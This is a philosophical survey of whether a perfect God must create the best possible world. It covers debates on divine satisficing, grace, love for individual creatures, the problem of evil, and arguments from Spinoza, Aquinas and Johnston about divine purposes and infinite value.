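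Adams concedes that God could have shown grace in this sense even by creating the best possible creatures, as long as he did not choose them for their excellence. Erik Wielenberg uses this concession against him. According to Lougheed (2022) in *God's Choice of a World*, Wielenberg argues that an act can show one virtue to an exceptional degree while also showing the lack of another. Kraay identifies the missing virtue as a disposition to pursue valuable states of affairs in proportion to their value. If God could show grace in the best world too, he could apparently have had both virtues by creating it.

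Adams's best answer is that the two dispositions conflict. An agent that pursues each good in proportion to its value has to compare the people it might create, whereas a gracious agent doesn't mind how such comparisons turn out. If so, no agent can have both dispositions in full, and we have to decide which belongs to moral perfection. This shows that Adams's position is consistent, but it gives Wielenberg no reason to change his mind, because he can choose the other disposition.

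Kraay lists Basinger, M. L. Thomas, Richard Gale and Grover among the critics who reject Adams's account of grace or his use of it here. Grover objects to its use, because grace is an attitude to persons and a world is not a person. The best world need not contain the best creatures, and Leibniz denied that there is a best possible creature. Leibniz's God makes his final choice between whole worlds by their overall harmony, which leaves him free to love every creature in the chosen world whatever its merits. Grover concludes that even if Adams is right that God need not choose the best creatures, it does not follow that God need not choose the best world.

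Adams can reply by using feature 1. Ann and Bob cannot exist in World E, so an agent that wants to create and love them in particular has to pass over the better world. Love for persons can then affect the choice of a world without being love for a world. But this reply needs a reason for God to choose Ann and Bob, and grace explains only why he wouldn't reject them for being less excellent than Cath and Dev.

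Adams's argument faces a further difficulty if E is better in welfare. Merit makes a person worthy of love, and Ann is no less worthy for living at level 9 when Cath would live at level 10. A God who ignored merit could still care how well people's lives go, and could create E for that reason. Adams's argument therefore applies to a welfare maximiser only if it relies on love for particular people.

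Rowe objects that a supremely perfect being would create the best even without a duty to do so. Adams does not overlook this objection, since his discussion of character covers the whole moral ideal, including nobility and generosity as well as duty. The objection depends on whether a better result always makes for a better act. Rowe holds that if God's act of creation could have been better, God could have been better too. Adams does not address this point, but he could reply that creating E would not have been the better act, because an agent that creates D out of grace lacks nothing that the moral ideal requires.

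### Two ways of choosing the lesser world

In *Can God Satisfice?*, Kraay (2013) reads Adams as appealing to satisficing without using the word. To satisfice is to choose an option because it is good enough. Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s for people who lack the information and computing power to find the best option. A perfect agent has no such limits, so it would have to satisfice in a more controversial way, by choosing an option it knows is not the best.

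Kraay argues that the usual defences of this kind of satisficing don't carry over to God. Michael Slote appeals to moderation, since a person may turn down a second dessert because she is content without it. But she gives up her own pleasure, whereas a creator who prefers D to E is deciding how well other people will live. Slote and Michael Weber also suggest that an option can be worse from one legitimate point of view and better from another. But people who say that God may create a lesser world mean that it is objectively worse.

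Kraay thinks that even if a defence did carry over, it would fall short. It would show that God is permitted to create D, but God is supposed to be an agent that no possible agent could surpass. Slote himself distinguishes between being rational and being ideally rational. Kraay concludes that nobody has yet shown that God can satisfice, though he does not claim to have proved it impossible.

Tucker accepts most of this but thinks that it misses Adams, because Adams needs only motivated submaximisation. Tucker defines the two kinds of choice for an agent that knows all its options and how they rank:

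- An agent satisfices if it aims, purely for its own sake, at some amount of a good that is less than it could get, and chooses a lesser option because it knows that the option achieves this aim.
- An agent submaximises with motivation if it aims at as much of the good as it can get, but chooses a lesser option because of some countervailing consideration.

Two agents could both create D for different reasons. One wants everybody to live at level 8 or above and has no further aim concerning welfare. The other wants as much welfare as possible and sees E's two extra units as a reason to create E, but it loves Ann and Bob, who would exist only in D. We couldn't tell from the choice of D alone which agent had made it, but the two would choose differently from some other sets of options.

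| Worlds available | Agent that wants level 8 or above | Agent that wants the most welfare but loves Ann and Bob |
|---|---|---|
| D (Ann and Bob at 9), E (Cath and Dev at 10) | Either | D, if its love is strong enough |
| D, E, and a world with Ann and Bob at 9.5 | Any of the three | Ann and Bob at 9.5, if its love is strong enough |
| E, and a world with two strangers at 9 | Either | E |

Love for Ann and Bob is no reason to leave them at a welfare level of 9 when they could have 9.5. The second agent also has no reason to choose the lesser world if it contains only strangers.

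Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, adds that a satisficer's choice is acceptable because the option is good enough, whereas a motivated submaximiser's is acceptable because the countervailing consideration is strong enough. Suppose that avoiding a lie justifies giving up at most 10 units of some good, and avoiding torture at most 100. It would then be right to give up 50 units to avoid torture but not to avoid a lie. Since the loss is the same in both cases, no fixed level of the good explains both verdicts.

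Tucker lists four commonly accepted reasons for taking a lesser option: there may be no best option, the agent may have special ties to particular people, the goods may be incommensurable, and the better option may violate someone's rights. Of these, only special ties matter for Adams. Many people think a woman may do what is best for her family even if she could do more good overall by helping others.

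Tucker supports his reading with the passage in which Adams says that weighty considerations may lead God to limit his kindness. But that passage is about making some creatures less happy so that others can exist with them, and it doesn't directly concern choosing a lesser world. Adams's remarks on grace don't fit either definition well, because an agent that doesn't care whether the people it loves are more or less valuable than others is not obviously aiming at the best, and isn't aiming at a threshold either. Tucker adds that, whatever Adams had in mind, Adams can say that God aims at the best world and has a competing reason. Adams can say this, but he would be conceding to Leibniz that God always has some reason to create the best world, and his account of grace doesn't require him to concede that.

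### What could outweigh the better world

In his 2021 paper, Kraay agrees that motivated submaximisation is plausible in ordinary human choices, but he asks which consideration could lead a perfect agent to choose D over E. The consideration would have to be independent of the reason for creating E, and strong enough that an agent could act on it and remain unsurpassable in goodness and rationality.

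Tucker proposes that God has a special connection with the people in the lesser world. Kraay objects that those people do not exist when God decides. Adams says that God cannot have obligations to merely possible people, and Kraay doesn't see how God could have special relationships with them either. Tucker had anticipated this objection, and compares God to someone who saves money for children she may have one day and favours them over strangers' future children.

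Adams could give another answer, because he speaks of God's *desire* to create and love certain creatures. An obligation to someone requires a person who can hold the corresponding right, but a desire can be for something that doesn't exist, such as a book one wants to write.

Kraay considers three answers to why God would want Ann and Bob in particular. Parents have a special tie to their children partly because they caused them to exist, but God would be the cause of anyone he created. Parents also love their own children more than other people's, but Kraay expects a perfect being to love everyone equally, including possible people if it loves them at all. Finally, God might prefer Ann and Bob for no reason. Kraay admits that a person can rationally choose a trashy novel over Flaubert because of such a preference, but he doubts that a perfectly rational agent would have groundless preferences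 or let them outweigh its reasons to create the best world.

Equal love is the hardest of these points for Adams to answer. If God loves all four people equally, his love gives him as much reason to choose E as D, and E's extra welfare seems decisive. A referee suggested to Kraay that people are not interchangeable, so God might love everyone equally and still prefer to create some of them. Kraay replies that this preference would also need a ground. Adams could refuse to give one. Grace is love that does not depend on the beloved comparing well with others, so to ask what makes Ann and Bob special is to ask for the kind of merit that grace does not require. This reply is consistent, but nobody who accepts Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason could accept it, since it leaves no reason why God loves Ann and Bob enough to choose D for them and does not do the same for Cath and Dev.

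Kraay also poses a dilemma. God's connection with Ann and Bob must be special enough to justify creating D, but if it is too special, it makes D the better world. Suppose we add the connection's value to D's total. If it adds 1 unit, D scores 19, which is still less than E's 20. If it adds 3, D scores 21, and God has chosen the best world.

In his 2016 papers, Tucker replies to the second half of this dilemma. He warns against assuming that whatever affects the quality of a choice also affects the quality of the options. A promise can make it right to keep an appointment even if keeping it would make the world no better. If love works the same way, it can justify creating D without raising D's score. The first half remains, because someone still has to explain why love for these two people is weighty enough.

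Kraay and Tucker also disagree about whether a permissible choice could be less than perfect. Tucker argues that an agent has to sacrifice something to do more than morality requires. God would give up nothing by creating E, so creating E could not go beyond what morality requires, and a God who created D would not have failed to do something that does. Kraay answers that volunteers often do more than they must without any loss to themselves. The lack of sacrifice also supports Kraay in another way, because people's most common excuse for not doing better is what they would have to give up.

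### Tucker's defence of satisficing

Tucker had treated satisficing as a liability for the believer, but he did not think the objections to it succeed. Ben Bradley objects that a satisficer does worse than it could when there is no reason not to do what is best. In *How to think about satisficing*, Tucker imagines a choice between 9 million units of welfare and 9 million and one. The 9 million units are equally a reason to take either amount, so they do not count against either, and someone who takes the smaller amount is not submaximising with motivation. For that choice to be acceptable, the extra unit must be what Tucker calls a merely justifying reason, one that makes it rational to take the larger amount without making it a failure to take the smaller one.

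Tucker (2021), in *Full Goodness and Divine Satisficing*, a shorter version of a 2020 article, argues that God's own reasons have this structure. A requiring reason makes it a failure not to act, unless something outweighs that reason. On Tucker's view, God has requiring reasons to make each creature's life *fully good*, and merely justifying reasons to make it any better. A life is fully good when it has all the goodness it ought to have. For example, a human being ought to have sight but need not be omniscient.

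He illustrates the threshold with a person called Singleton, whose whole life contains one unit of pleasure and no pain. This seems a bad life even if we consider only pleasure and pain, yet it contains some of the good thing and none of the bad. Tucker's explanation is that human beings ought to have more pleasure than this. He then argues as follows:

1. Some lives ought to be better than they are, while others are already as good as they ought to be.
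2. This is a difference in kind, and an ethical theory is better if it matches such a difference with a difference in kind between our reasons.
3. Therefore God's requiring reasons to improve a creature's life stop at full goodness.

The argument depends mainly on the second step. Someone who thinks that God always has a requiring reason to improve a life could accept the threshold and say that the reason becomes much weaker above it. Tucker considers this reply and answers that his own view gives a closer fit, but this is only modest support for a conclusion about what a perfect being would do.

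He deals with Kraay's distinction between permissible and perfect choices by defining a rational divine act as one worthy of being chosen by an absolutely perfect being. On this definition, an act is rational for God exactly when it is good enough for God. Kraay could accept the definition and still ask why we should think that stopping at full goodness is rational in that sense.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that God may create D when he could create E. If a human life is fully good at level 8, God has no requiring reason to raise Ann above level 9, but making E would create other people rather than raise Ann. Tucker says that God's reasons to improve the world as a whole may have a different structure from his reasons to improve a creature's life. To defend the choice of D, Tucker would have to show that God's reasons to improve the world also stop at a threshold.

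### Whether the actual world is good enough

If God may choose a world that is less than the best, the argument from evil needs a new first premise. Kraay's is that if God exists, the actual world is good enough. The critic then argues that the actual world is not good enough, so God does not exist. To make this argument, the critic has to say what "good enough" means.

Tucker's threshold, a fully good life, makes the critic's case easier. Suffering deprives a creature of something it ought to have, so God needs a countervailing consideration to permit it. The threshold is also high, since "the worst fully good life is a pretty awesome life". A God who satisfices in this way need not give anyone the greatest possible welfare, but he does need a justification for much of the misery in the actual world.

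Adams's conditions are less demanding, and Grover doubts that the actual world meets even these. He thinks feature 3 probably holds, because people owe their existence to earlier evils. His maternal grandparents, for example, would almost certainly not have met without the First World War. God could perhaps have brought the same people together without the war, but Grover follows a later paper by Adams in holding that people reasonably care about their projects, friendships and history. They would have no reason to wish for a better life that had none of these.

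Feature 2 is harder to believe, because some lives are short and full of pain. Believers can answer that such people are compensated after death. Grover replies that an afterlife without frustration or sadness would be very different from their present life. If they have reason to care about such a different life, then God could have given them a better life from the start, and feature 3 fails. If they have no reason to care about it, it cannot make up for their misery, and feature 2 fails.

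Grover allows that there are possible replies. Some theologians hold that people develop through suffering and continue to develop after death, so that the later life grows out of the earlier one. But a believer who says this is already explaining why God permits suffering, and needs that explanation before claiming that the world meets Adams's conditions.

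## The view that goodness is owed to each individual and not to a total

Robert Adams asks whether anyone would have a complaint against an agent that created a lesser world. Koons also starts from what a perfect agent does for particular creatures, but he goes further and denies that such an agent has any reason to care about a total.

### Koons's two readings

Koons distinguishes two readings of the claim that, other things being equal, God has a reason to minimise what is bad for creatures. On the *total reading*, God has one reason, which concerns a sum across everybody, while on the *individual reading* he has a separate reason for each actual creature. Koons accepts the individual reading even for sentient animals, though he thinks God's reasons get weaker further down the evolutionary scale. He rejects the total reading because he doubts that pain and death are bad in themselves, as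 opposed to bad for whoever suffers them. That doubt doesn't quite settle the matter, since someone could agree that pain is bad only for the sufferer and still think it worse when more people suffer.

Suppose that Gwen and Hal both exist, and that an agent can spare only one of them from pain. Gwen would suffer 3 units and Hal would suffer 5. On the total reading, the agent has a reason to let Gwen suffer, because 3 is less than 5. On the individual reading, it has one reason to spare Gwen her 3 units and another to spare Hal his 5. It may choose to help Hal because he would suffer more, but it needs a further principle to do so.

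The readings differ more sharply when the agent is deciding whether to create someone. Suppose Hal does not exist yet and would suffer 5 units of pain if he did. The total reading gives the agent a reason not to create him, but the individual reading does not, because Koons counts the creature's existence among the things that must stay equal. Anyone who thinks there is such a reason would have to say that God has a duty to a merely possible person, or loves one, or that a life with more bad than good is bad in itself. Koons finds none of these claims plausible.

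### Love and existence

Koons relies on this point about existence in a larger argument. He thinks that a natural world distinct from God can exist only if God binds himself in advance not to intervene in it, except in special circumstances. A critic may object that a God who loved his future creatures would not have bound himself in a way that let them suffer. Koons answers with what he calls the Principle of the Existential Presupposition of Love. If an action is logically necessary for someone's existence, performing it cannot count decisively against the claim that the agent loves that person. He argues for it as follows:

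1. If two persons can exist together, it is possible for one to love the other.
2. Necessarily, if one person loves another, both exist.
3. If an agent's action is logically necessary for a person's existence, the agent performs it in every possible situation in which both exist.
4. Therefore, there is a possible situation in which the agent performs the action and loves the person.

Koons finds it plausible that no actual creature could have existed without the events that led up to it. If so, the principle covers everything God did before a creature existed, including binding himself, but not God's later failure to help the creature. For that failure, Koons relies on the separate claim that a binding resolution gives God an overriding moral reason to keep it.

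The argument is valid, but it shows only that the action is compatible with love. Someone who loves a small child could still leave her alone for a weekend, but doing so is good evidence of a lack of love. A critic can also reject step 1 in the disputed cases, for example by denying that a perfect agent could both create and love someone who could exist only in unrelieved agony.

Koons also has to rely heavily on the principle, because he allows God's resolution to have exceptions. God might intervene to show that a prophet is genuine, or in answer to certain prayers. This raises the question of why God did not add an exception for the torture of children. Koons would say that different people would have existed under a different resolution, so God's love for the actual children gave him no reason to add one.

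### Creating someone who will suffer

Robert Adams required that no creature have a life so miserable that the creature would have been better off never existing. Koons drops this requirement because he doubts that anyone could be better off not existing. Someone who never exists isn't well off or badly off.

He applies the same reasoning to parents who knowingly conceive a child with a painful and fatal genetic disease, when that child could not have existed without the disease. He accepts that conceiving the child neither wrongs it nor shows a lack of love for it. The parents show their love by how well they then care for it. He thinks such a choice is usually wrong because of its effect on other people, whom the parents could have helped with the same time and money. If the family lived alone on an island, the parents would have done nothing wrong, and the act might even be "morally exemplary".

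Many people will find this very hard to accept. Parents watching a child die in pain may wish, for her sake, that they had never conceived her, and the wish seems to come from love. They may mean only that her life contains far more that is bad for her than good, without comparing her to someone who doesn't exist. Koons seems able to make sense of weighing the bad in a life against the good, because he does it himself when he discusses possible people who would suffer "more bad than good".

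Koons answers that pain is a form of awareness, and that awareness as such is good, so a life's overall value cannot fall below zero. But even if awareness has some value, agony could be bad enough for the sufferer to outweigh it. Koons also says that God had good reason to create a natural world, although no creature existed yet to benefit from it. He then needs to explain why an agent cannot likewise have a reason not to create a wretched life before anyone exists to suffer it. He could say that every life is good on the whole, but that depends on his claim about pain.

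In *Non-Identity Theodicy*, Vitale (2020) is close to Koons in thinking that God wanted particular people: "God wasn't after a better world; he was after you." But Vitale thinks a perfect agent must love each person as well as wrong nobody, and he argues that harming someone can count against loving them even if the agent had no obligation not to harm them. For example, a boy who cuts mice open for fun does not love them, even if he has no duties to them.

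Koons agrees that God may harm creatures by causing the painful conditions without which they could not exist, but he replies that harm shows a lack of love only if it leaves the victim worse off than some baseline. Someone who could not have existed without the harm has no such baseline. The mice would have been better off if the boy had left them alone, so that example doesn't refute him. Still, comparing the victim with a baseline shows only whether the victim has lost anything, and love also depends on what the agent cares about. An agent that cared steadily about the welfare of anyone it created would apparently count a lifetime of pain as a reason not to create that person. Vitale avoids the most extreme case because he supposes that God offers eternal life to the people he creates.

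### Marilyn Adams on a good life for each person

Marilyn Adams asks for more than Koons does. In *Horrendous Evil and the Goodness of God*, she wants God to be good to each person as well as to produce global goods. She tests this against what she calls horrendous evils, which give us reason to doubt whether the life of anyone who suffers or commits them could be a great good to that person on the whole. Her examples include slow starvation and torture meant to destroy someone's personality. She also mentions a truck driver who accidentally runs over his own child, and she doubts that he could take comfort in learning that the death was one of the evils required for the best available world.

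Adams therefore requires God to give every person a life that is, on the whole, a great good to that person. In the three invented worlds below, a life counts as a great good at level 10 or above.

| World | Welfare levels | Total | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | nine people at 30, one at −5 | 265 | −5 |
| K | ten people at 12 | 120 | 12 |
| L | nine people at 30, one at 11 | 281 | 11 |

An agent maximising total welfare ranks J above K, but Adams's requirement excludes J, because one person's life in J is not good for that person. The requirement allows both K and L, so it also differs from maximin, which prefers K to L. Adams sets a minimum for every life, and an agent could still maximise some welfare function among the worlds that meet it.

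Adams supports the requirement by adapting a thought experiment from the political philosopher John Rawls. People consider whether to enter a world as a human being without knowing whose life they would have. Adams thinks it would be irrational for them to enter any world where horrors permanently ruin lives, because human life there would be a bad bet. The thought experiment doesn't establish this by itself, since someone who went by average prospects would enter J, where the average is 26.5. To explain the refusal, Adams must assume either that horrors are far worse than −5 or that people will not risk them at all. She does hold that no collection of worldly goods can make up for the worst horrors.

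Adams thinks that intimacy with God after death, a good incommensurate with every worldly good and evil, can make up for horrors. It would *engulf* the horror, or vastly outweigh it. Adams expects God to go further and *defeat* the horror by making it part of something good, much as an ugly patch of colour may contribute to a beautiful painting. She suggests that victims might come to see their suffering as a way of identifying with Christ, or that God might thank them for it. She adds that a defeated horror is no less unjust or horrific.

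Adams does not claim to know why God permits horrors. She compares people to a two-year-old heart patient who cannot understand why his mother allows the surgery but knows from her care that she loves him. This is a reasonable explanation of how God could be good to a victim, but it does not explain why an omnipotent agent, unlike the mother, could not have provided the same intimacy without the pain.

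### Suffering for the sufferer's own benefit

According to a review of *Wandering in Darkness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher of religion Eleonore Stump requires that, in each instance of suffering, the good for which God causes or allows it benefit the sufferer. In her lecture notes *The Problem of Suffering*, Stump (2013) says that suffering is bad because it keeps people from being what they ought to be or from having what their hearts desire. She asks whether God's allowing it helps the sufferer become what that person ought to be, and whether it is the best available means.

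Maitzen (2019), in *Normative Objections to Theism*, agrees that nothing else could justify a perfect God in permitting undeserved suffering. He illustrates the requirement with a child who gets a lollipop after a vaccination. The lollipop compensates the child for the pain, but only the immunity justifies it. By this standard, the happy afterlife in Marilyn Adams's account only compensates for suffering, unless the suffering was the only or best way to achieve that afterlife.

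Maitzen also gives an example in which the requirement conflicts with maximising total welfare. Doctors used to treat children bitten by rabid animals with 21 long injections in the abdomen. This was permissible because the child benefited. It would be seriously wrong to give a child the same injections to spare everyone else in the world a mild headache, even if the headaches added up to more pain than the injections.

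Maitzen accepts the requirement but uses it against belief in God. He discusses Dominick Calhoun, a four-year-old boy in Michigan whose mother's boyfriend tortured him to death. Maitzen argues that if God exists and permits suffering only for the sufferer's benefit, a neighbour would have had no more duty to stop Dominick's torture than to stop a vaccination. He also argues that greater suffering needs a greater justification, so a believer should think torture more likely than a headache to benefit the victim. Believers would then have more reason to prevent the headache than the torture, a result he calls "reverse triage".

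Maitzen considers several replies. Rob Lovering argues that we may have a duty to prevent a seriously immoral act even if its victim would gain from it. Maitzen answers that the rabies injections stop being wrong once they benefit the child. But he overlooks that a torturer, unlike a doctor, does not act for the child's sake. Daniel Howard-Snyder suggests that God's *permission* of the suffering has to benefit the victim, not the suffering itself. A neighbour might then still have a duty to intervene. Maitzen replies that God is always better placed than any neighbour to prevent the suffering. But if the benefit comes from God's holding back, his being better placed doesn't show that he should intervene. Howard-Snyder's difficulty is explaining how God's holding back could have benefited Dominick, whom nobody rescued.

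Koons has a similar complaint about Stump and Marilyn Adams. He wants to relieve people's suffering because he cares about their welfare and believes that suffering is bad for them overall. If every evil were an indispensable part of a greater good for the sufferer, this motive would make no sense. The complaint fits Stump's principle better than Adams's, because Adams thinks that God can defeat a horror after it has happened but doesn't say that the victim would have been worse off without it. Stump partly avoids the complaint too, by limiting her defence in *Wandering in Darkness* to adults with full mental function. She therefore doesn't have to say that torture benefits a four-year-old, but she leaves Dominick's case unexplained.

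### Never using one person's suffering for another's gain

People often defend God for allowing suffering by pointing to benefits for others, such as freedom for wrongdoers or the chance for bystanders to act well. In *Perfection, Evil, and Morality*, Maitzen (2017) regards allowing suffering for such benefits as exploitation. If a champion swimmer saw a toddler drowning in water a metre deep and did nothing, so that a novice could have the chance to save the child, nobody would excuse the champion. Maitzen thinks God is in the same position but better able to help.

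James Sterba, a political philosopher, turns the idea into rules. Sterba, in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?*, allows that God may let people form evil intentions and even begin to act on them. His rules concern the final stage, when the victim suffers serious harm:

1. Prevent such harm when you can easily do so without violating anyone's rights.
2. Do not permit it simply to provide people with goods that they would morally prefer not to have.
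3. Do not permit it in order to provide goods to which people have no right, when there are countless unobjectionable ways of providing them.

The second rule concerns goods that depend on wrongdoing. A victim of assault has a right to medical care, but she would have preferred that someone stop the assault. Sterba argues that a perfectly good and omnipotent being would follow all three rules and so would have prevented horrendous wrongs, and he concludes that no such being exists. His rules apply to permitting evil, so they demand more than the ban on intending evil that Mark Murphy defends.

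*In Answer to the Pauline Principle* replies that victims may reasonably consent to their suffering. This is a promising answer to the second rule, which depends on what people would prefer. It helps less with a child who dies before she can understand what she would be consenting to, unless her later consent, perhaps after death, can justify what God had already permitted. Consent also doesn't show that God had no better way to provide the good, which is the issue in the third rule.

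Another reply is that God has no obligations at all. Maitzen reports that Marilyn Adams takes this view, partly because she thinks agents have obligations only to those on whom they depend for their existence. He objects that people usually think the reverse, that their strongest duties are to those who depend on them, such as infants. On Adams's view, God's goodness to individuals is not literally owed to them. This only partly protects her from Sterba's argument, because she also holds that God loves each person, and love would be a reason to stop an assault even if God had no duty to do so.

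Sterba's rules exclude some worlds from the agent's options but don't determine which of the others it should choose. Like Marilyn Adams's minimum, they could therefore apply to a maximiser. They count against a model in which the agent would permit anything for the sake of a higher total.

### When people's interests conflict

Koons says that God aims at each existing creature's near-term welfare, and that his concern for each limits what he does for the others. He doesn't say how to decide between creatures when their interests conflict. Suppose one person stands to lose 5 units of welfare, ten others stand to lose 1 unit each, and the agent cannot prevent both outcomes. If it adds up the losses, it will protect the ten, who would lose 10 units in total. If it compares people one at a time, it will protect the one who would lose 5, because nobody else would lose as much.

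An agent that loves each person separately but adds up their welfare still aggregates. When it compares worlds that contain the same people, it makes the same choices as a maximiser of total welfare. An agent that compares people one at a time does not aggregate, but it would let a million people lose 4 units of welfare each to save one person from losing 5. Koons could say that love permits either choice, which would suit his view that many values are incommensurable, but love for individuals would then not determine what the agent does.

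Philosophers also disagree about whether God loves everyone equally. Parker reports in *Review of Love, Divine and Human* that Jeff Jordan believes God loves everyone, but some people more than others. Talbott argues in *The Topography of Divine Love* that Jordan's case against equally intense love fails. If Jordan is right, God might give some people's losses more weight, but would still have to decide whether to add the weighted losses together.

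An omnipotent agent would not face many of the choices people face about whom to save. Sterba observes that a human rescuer may have to abandon two people to save five others from robbery and assault, but that God could save all seven. Sterba argues that logic could not prevent God from doing so, because people fail to save all seven only when they lack the physical means. If it were logically impossible for God to save them all, God would be less powerful than people are.

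This is convincing for assaults, but some goods exclude each other however powerful an agent is. If Gwen and Hal each want to win the same race outright, God cannot satisfy both. He can give Hal something else Hal values, so that Hal's life goes just as well overall. But he may be unable to do so if what Hal loses has no substitute, as people sometimes feel when the person they love marries someone else.

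More serious conflicts return if God has bound himself to a regular natural order, as Koons believes. Rain that saves Gwen's crop may flood Hal's house, and God can't always help them both without breaking his commitment. These conflicts come from God's own commitment, so it matters whether he had good reason to make it.

Koons concludes that God maximises nothing overall. He argues that maximising makes sense only under constraints, and that an omnipotent creator faces none. But if only three worlds were possible, an agent able to create any of them could still pick the one that scores highest. Unlimited options are a problem for a maximiser only if none of them scores highest.

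Koons's principle about love gives him a better argument. It implies that love for individuals cannot guide the choice of whom to create, because before creation there is no one to love. Total welfare is higher in World B, with four people at level 6, than in World A, with two people at level 10, but love gives the agent no reason to create the people in either world. Koons says that at this stage God aims simply to create good things, and both worlds would satisfy that aim.

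## The view that a perfect agent has no need to maximise

Koons denies that God maximises anything, but thinks God creates for the purpose of bringing good things into existence. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) denied that God has purposes at all. He argued that an agent acts for an end only if it lacks something, and that God lacks nothing. Mark Murphy, a philosopher at Georgetown University, allows God to have purposes, but argues that God may promote creatures' welfare and needs no excuse for not doing so, because their welfare doesn't give a perfect being the kind of reason it gives people.

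### The argument from lack

Spinoza thought that people credit God with purposes because they judge him by themselves. People look for what is useful to them. When they find useful things that they did not make, such as plants to eat and a sea full of fish, they suppose that someone with a mind like theirs made these things for them. This may explain why people hold the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. For that, Spinoza had further arguments, one of which is that a God with purposes would be imperfect:

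1. An agent that acts for an end desires something.
2. Whatever an agent desires, it lacks.
3. A perfect being lacks nothing.
4. Therefore a perfect being does not act for an end.

If this is right, a perfect being doesn't aim at the greatest welfare, because it doesn't aim at anything.

The twentieth-century economist Ludwig von Mises reached a similar conclusion in *Human Action*, starting from a general theory of why people act. He held that a being acts only to remove its discontent. An almighty being would have removed all its discontent in a single act, so it would have nothing left to do. Mises added that the categories of ends and means do not exist for such a being, since it can achieve any end without means. Spinoza concluded that God exists without purposes, whereas Mises thought that nobody can form a consistent idea of an absolutely perfect being, because life involves change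 and perfection excludes it.

The weakest premise in Spinoza's argument is step 2. If an agent lacks whatever does not exist yet, as a composer lacks the symphony she is about to write, then step 2 is plausible. But step 3 is not, since a being that has yet to create a world lacks a world. If to lack something is to be worse off without it, then step 3 is true, but step 2 is not, because people often want things that would leave them no better off. Someone who anonymously pays a stranger's hospital bill, for example, wants the stranger to recover and may expect to gain nothing from it. The argument needs one meaning of "lack" that makes both steps true, and Spinoza doesn't supply one.

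The word "discontent" causes the same trouble for Mises. If it means any preference for one state of affairs over another, a being could be discontented without having any defect. If it means an unpleasant feeling, Mises needs a reason to think nobody ever acts without one.

Spinoza could reply that the donor will be disappointed if the stranger dies, so her contentment depends on something outside her. Many theologians hold that God's happiness is complete and comes entirely from himself. They therefore have to say that God can will an outcome that makes no difference to his happiness. This makes God's will rather unlike human desire, but it isn't contradictory. People come close to it when they help someone and then forget about it.

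The argument therefore shows only that a perfect being lacks nothing itself. This makes the maximising model easier to apply, because a being with nothing to gain or lose has no interest of its own, such as the enjoyment in Don Page's model, to weigh against creatures' welfare.

Mises also says that an almighty being is under no pressure to choose between evils. This is true of choices forced by limited means. A doctor with unlimited medicine would not have to decide whom to treat. But an agent that makes World A actual cannot also make World C actual, however powerful it is, so it still has to choose between goods that exclude each other. Mises's remark about means is more useful to critics of religious belief. If God needs no means, he cannot excuse suffering as a means to something good unless the good would be logically impossible without it.

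Even if Spinoza's argument succeeded, it would support a conclusion about God's aims, not about which world exists. Spinoza believed that everything follows from God's nature by necessity. On that view, the set F of worlds that God could create has only one member, so God's "choice" trivially matches that of a maximiser, whichever welfare function we use. Spinoza would have had no interest in the world's welfare score. He thought that people call things good when they find them useful or pleasant, and that a thing is no less perfect for displeasing them. When he asked why God did not make everyone reasonable, he answered that God did not lack the material to create every degree of perfection, from the highest to the lowest.

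### Acting to share goodness

Theologians already had an account of how a complete being could act. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that an agent acts from what it already is and, by acting, passes some of its being and goodness on to other things. A fire warms a room because the fire is hot, and it does not need the room's warmth. In his view, God likewise creates to share his goodness and gains none by it.

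The eighteenth-century American theologian Jonathan Edwards also traced creation to God's fullness. Schultz (2010) argues that Edwards is not committed to saying that the world is part of God or flows from him automatically, because Edwards's God is inexhaustibly full and self-sufficient. Schultz also denies that Edwards thought God must value things according to their value. If Schultz is right, Edwards's God could create out of fullness without having to create whatever is most valuable.

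Theologians distinguished between acting from want and acting to make other things like oneself, but Spinoza thought the distinction did not help them. They had to admit that God made everything for his own sake and not for the sake of creatures, because before creation there was nothing except God for whose sake he could act. Spinoza concluded that, on their view, God must have lacked and desired the things he created the world to obtain.

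This reply confuses two ways of acting for one's own sake. An agent may want to benefit itself, or it may act out of regard for something it already has. A teacher who loves mathematics may teach it for the sake of mathematics, without supposing that mathematics will gain anything. Spinoza's claim that God could not have created for the sake of creatures is stronger, since Koons also thinks that God's love for creatures presupposes that they exist. But God still has a motive that concerns his own goodness and involves no gain.

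We can't predict from the motive which world to expect. Cohoe (2022), in *To What Extent Must Creatures Return to the One?*, compares creation to art. Bach's mastery of music explains why his Mass in B Minor exists, and we don't need to explain further why he didn't write a different mass. Outside circumstances explain some details, such as the five-part chorus, which suited the style of the Dresden court. God faces no outside circumstances, so Cohoe expects no explanation of why God made these creatures and not others. Leibniz would object that such a choice lacks a sufficient reason. Cohoe answers that the principle of sufficient reason can allow choices that lack this kind of explanation, as long as something explains why they lack it.

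The American philosopher Norman Kretzmann concluded from Aquinas's account that if goodness spreads by its very nature and God is perfect goodness, then God creates by nature and not by free choice. Rapaglia, in *Must God create a world?*, replies that for Aquinas the essence of goodness is to be a perfection, and so to be desirable in some way. A thing can be desirable without producing anything. Even if Kretzmann's argument succeeds, it shows only that God has to create something. Showing that God has to create the best world would require the further claim that goodness spreads as far as it can.

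Another answer to Kretzmann is that God doesn't need to create anything to express his goodness. The Magis Center's *is god free to create the world* quotes the philosopher John Wippel, who says that God perfectly achieves his end, the manifestation of his goodness, with or without creatures. Cohoe adds that in Christian doctrine God the Father eternally generates the Son, so God's goodness is already expressed within God. This answer protects God's freedom, but if God has already achieved his end, it's unclear what purpose creating the world serves.

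### Whether creation adds value

The philosopher Mark Johnston argues that a reality containing God is already unsurpassably good, so God could not have created in order to make it better. He distinguishes a decisive reason, which outweighs the reasons for every alternative, from an adequate reason, which no reason for an alternative outweighs. In his view, God had an adequate reason to create, which was to show his goodness, and an adequate reason not to, so either choice would have been intelligible.

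*God, Evil, and Infinite Value* sets out the arithmetic behind this denial. Following the mathematician Georg Cantor, Johnston takes God's value to be absolutely infinite, meaning that it exceeds the size of every infinite set. God exists in every possible world, so every world is infinitely good and none is better than another. Let G be God's value and T(w) the total welfare of creatures in world w. The overall value of the world is then

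V(w) = G + T(w).

The effect of making G infinite is easy to see in Worlds A, B and C.

| World | Creatures' total | Overall value if G = 1,000 | Overall value if G is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1,020 | Infinite |
| B | 24 | 1,024 | Infinite |
| C | 22 | 1,022 | Infinite |

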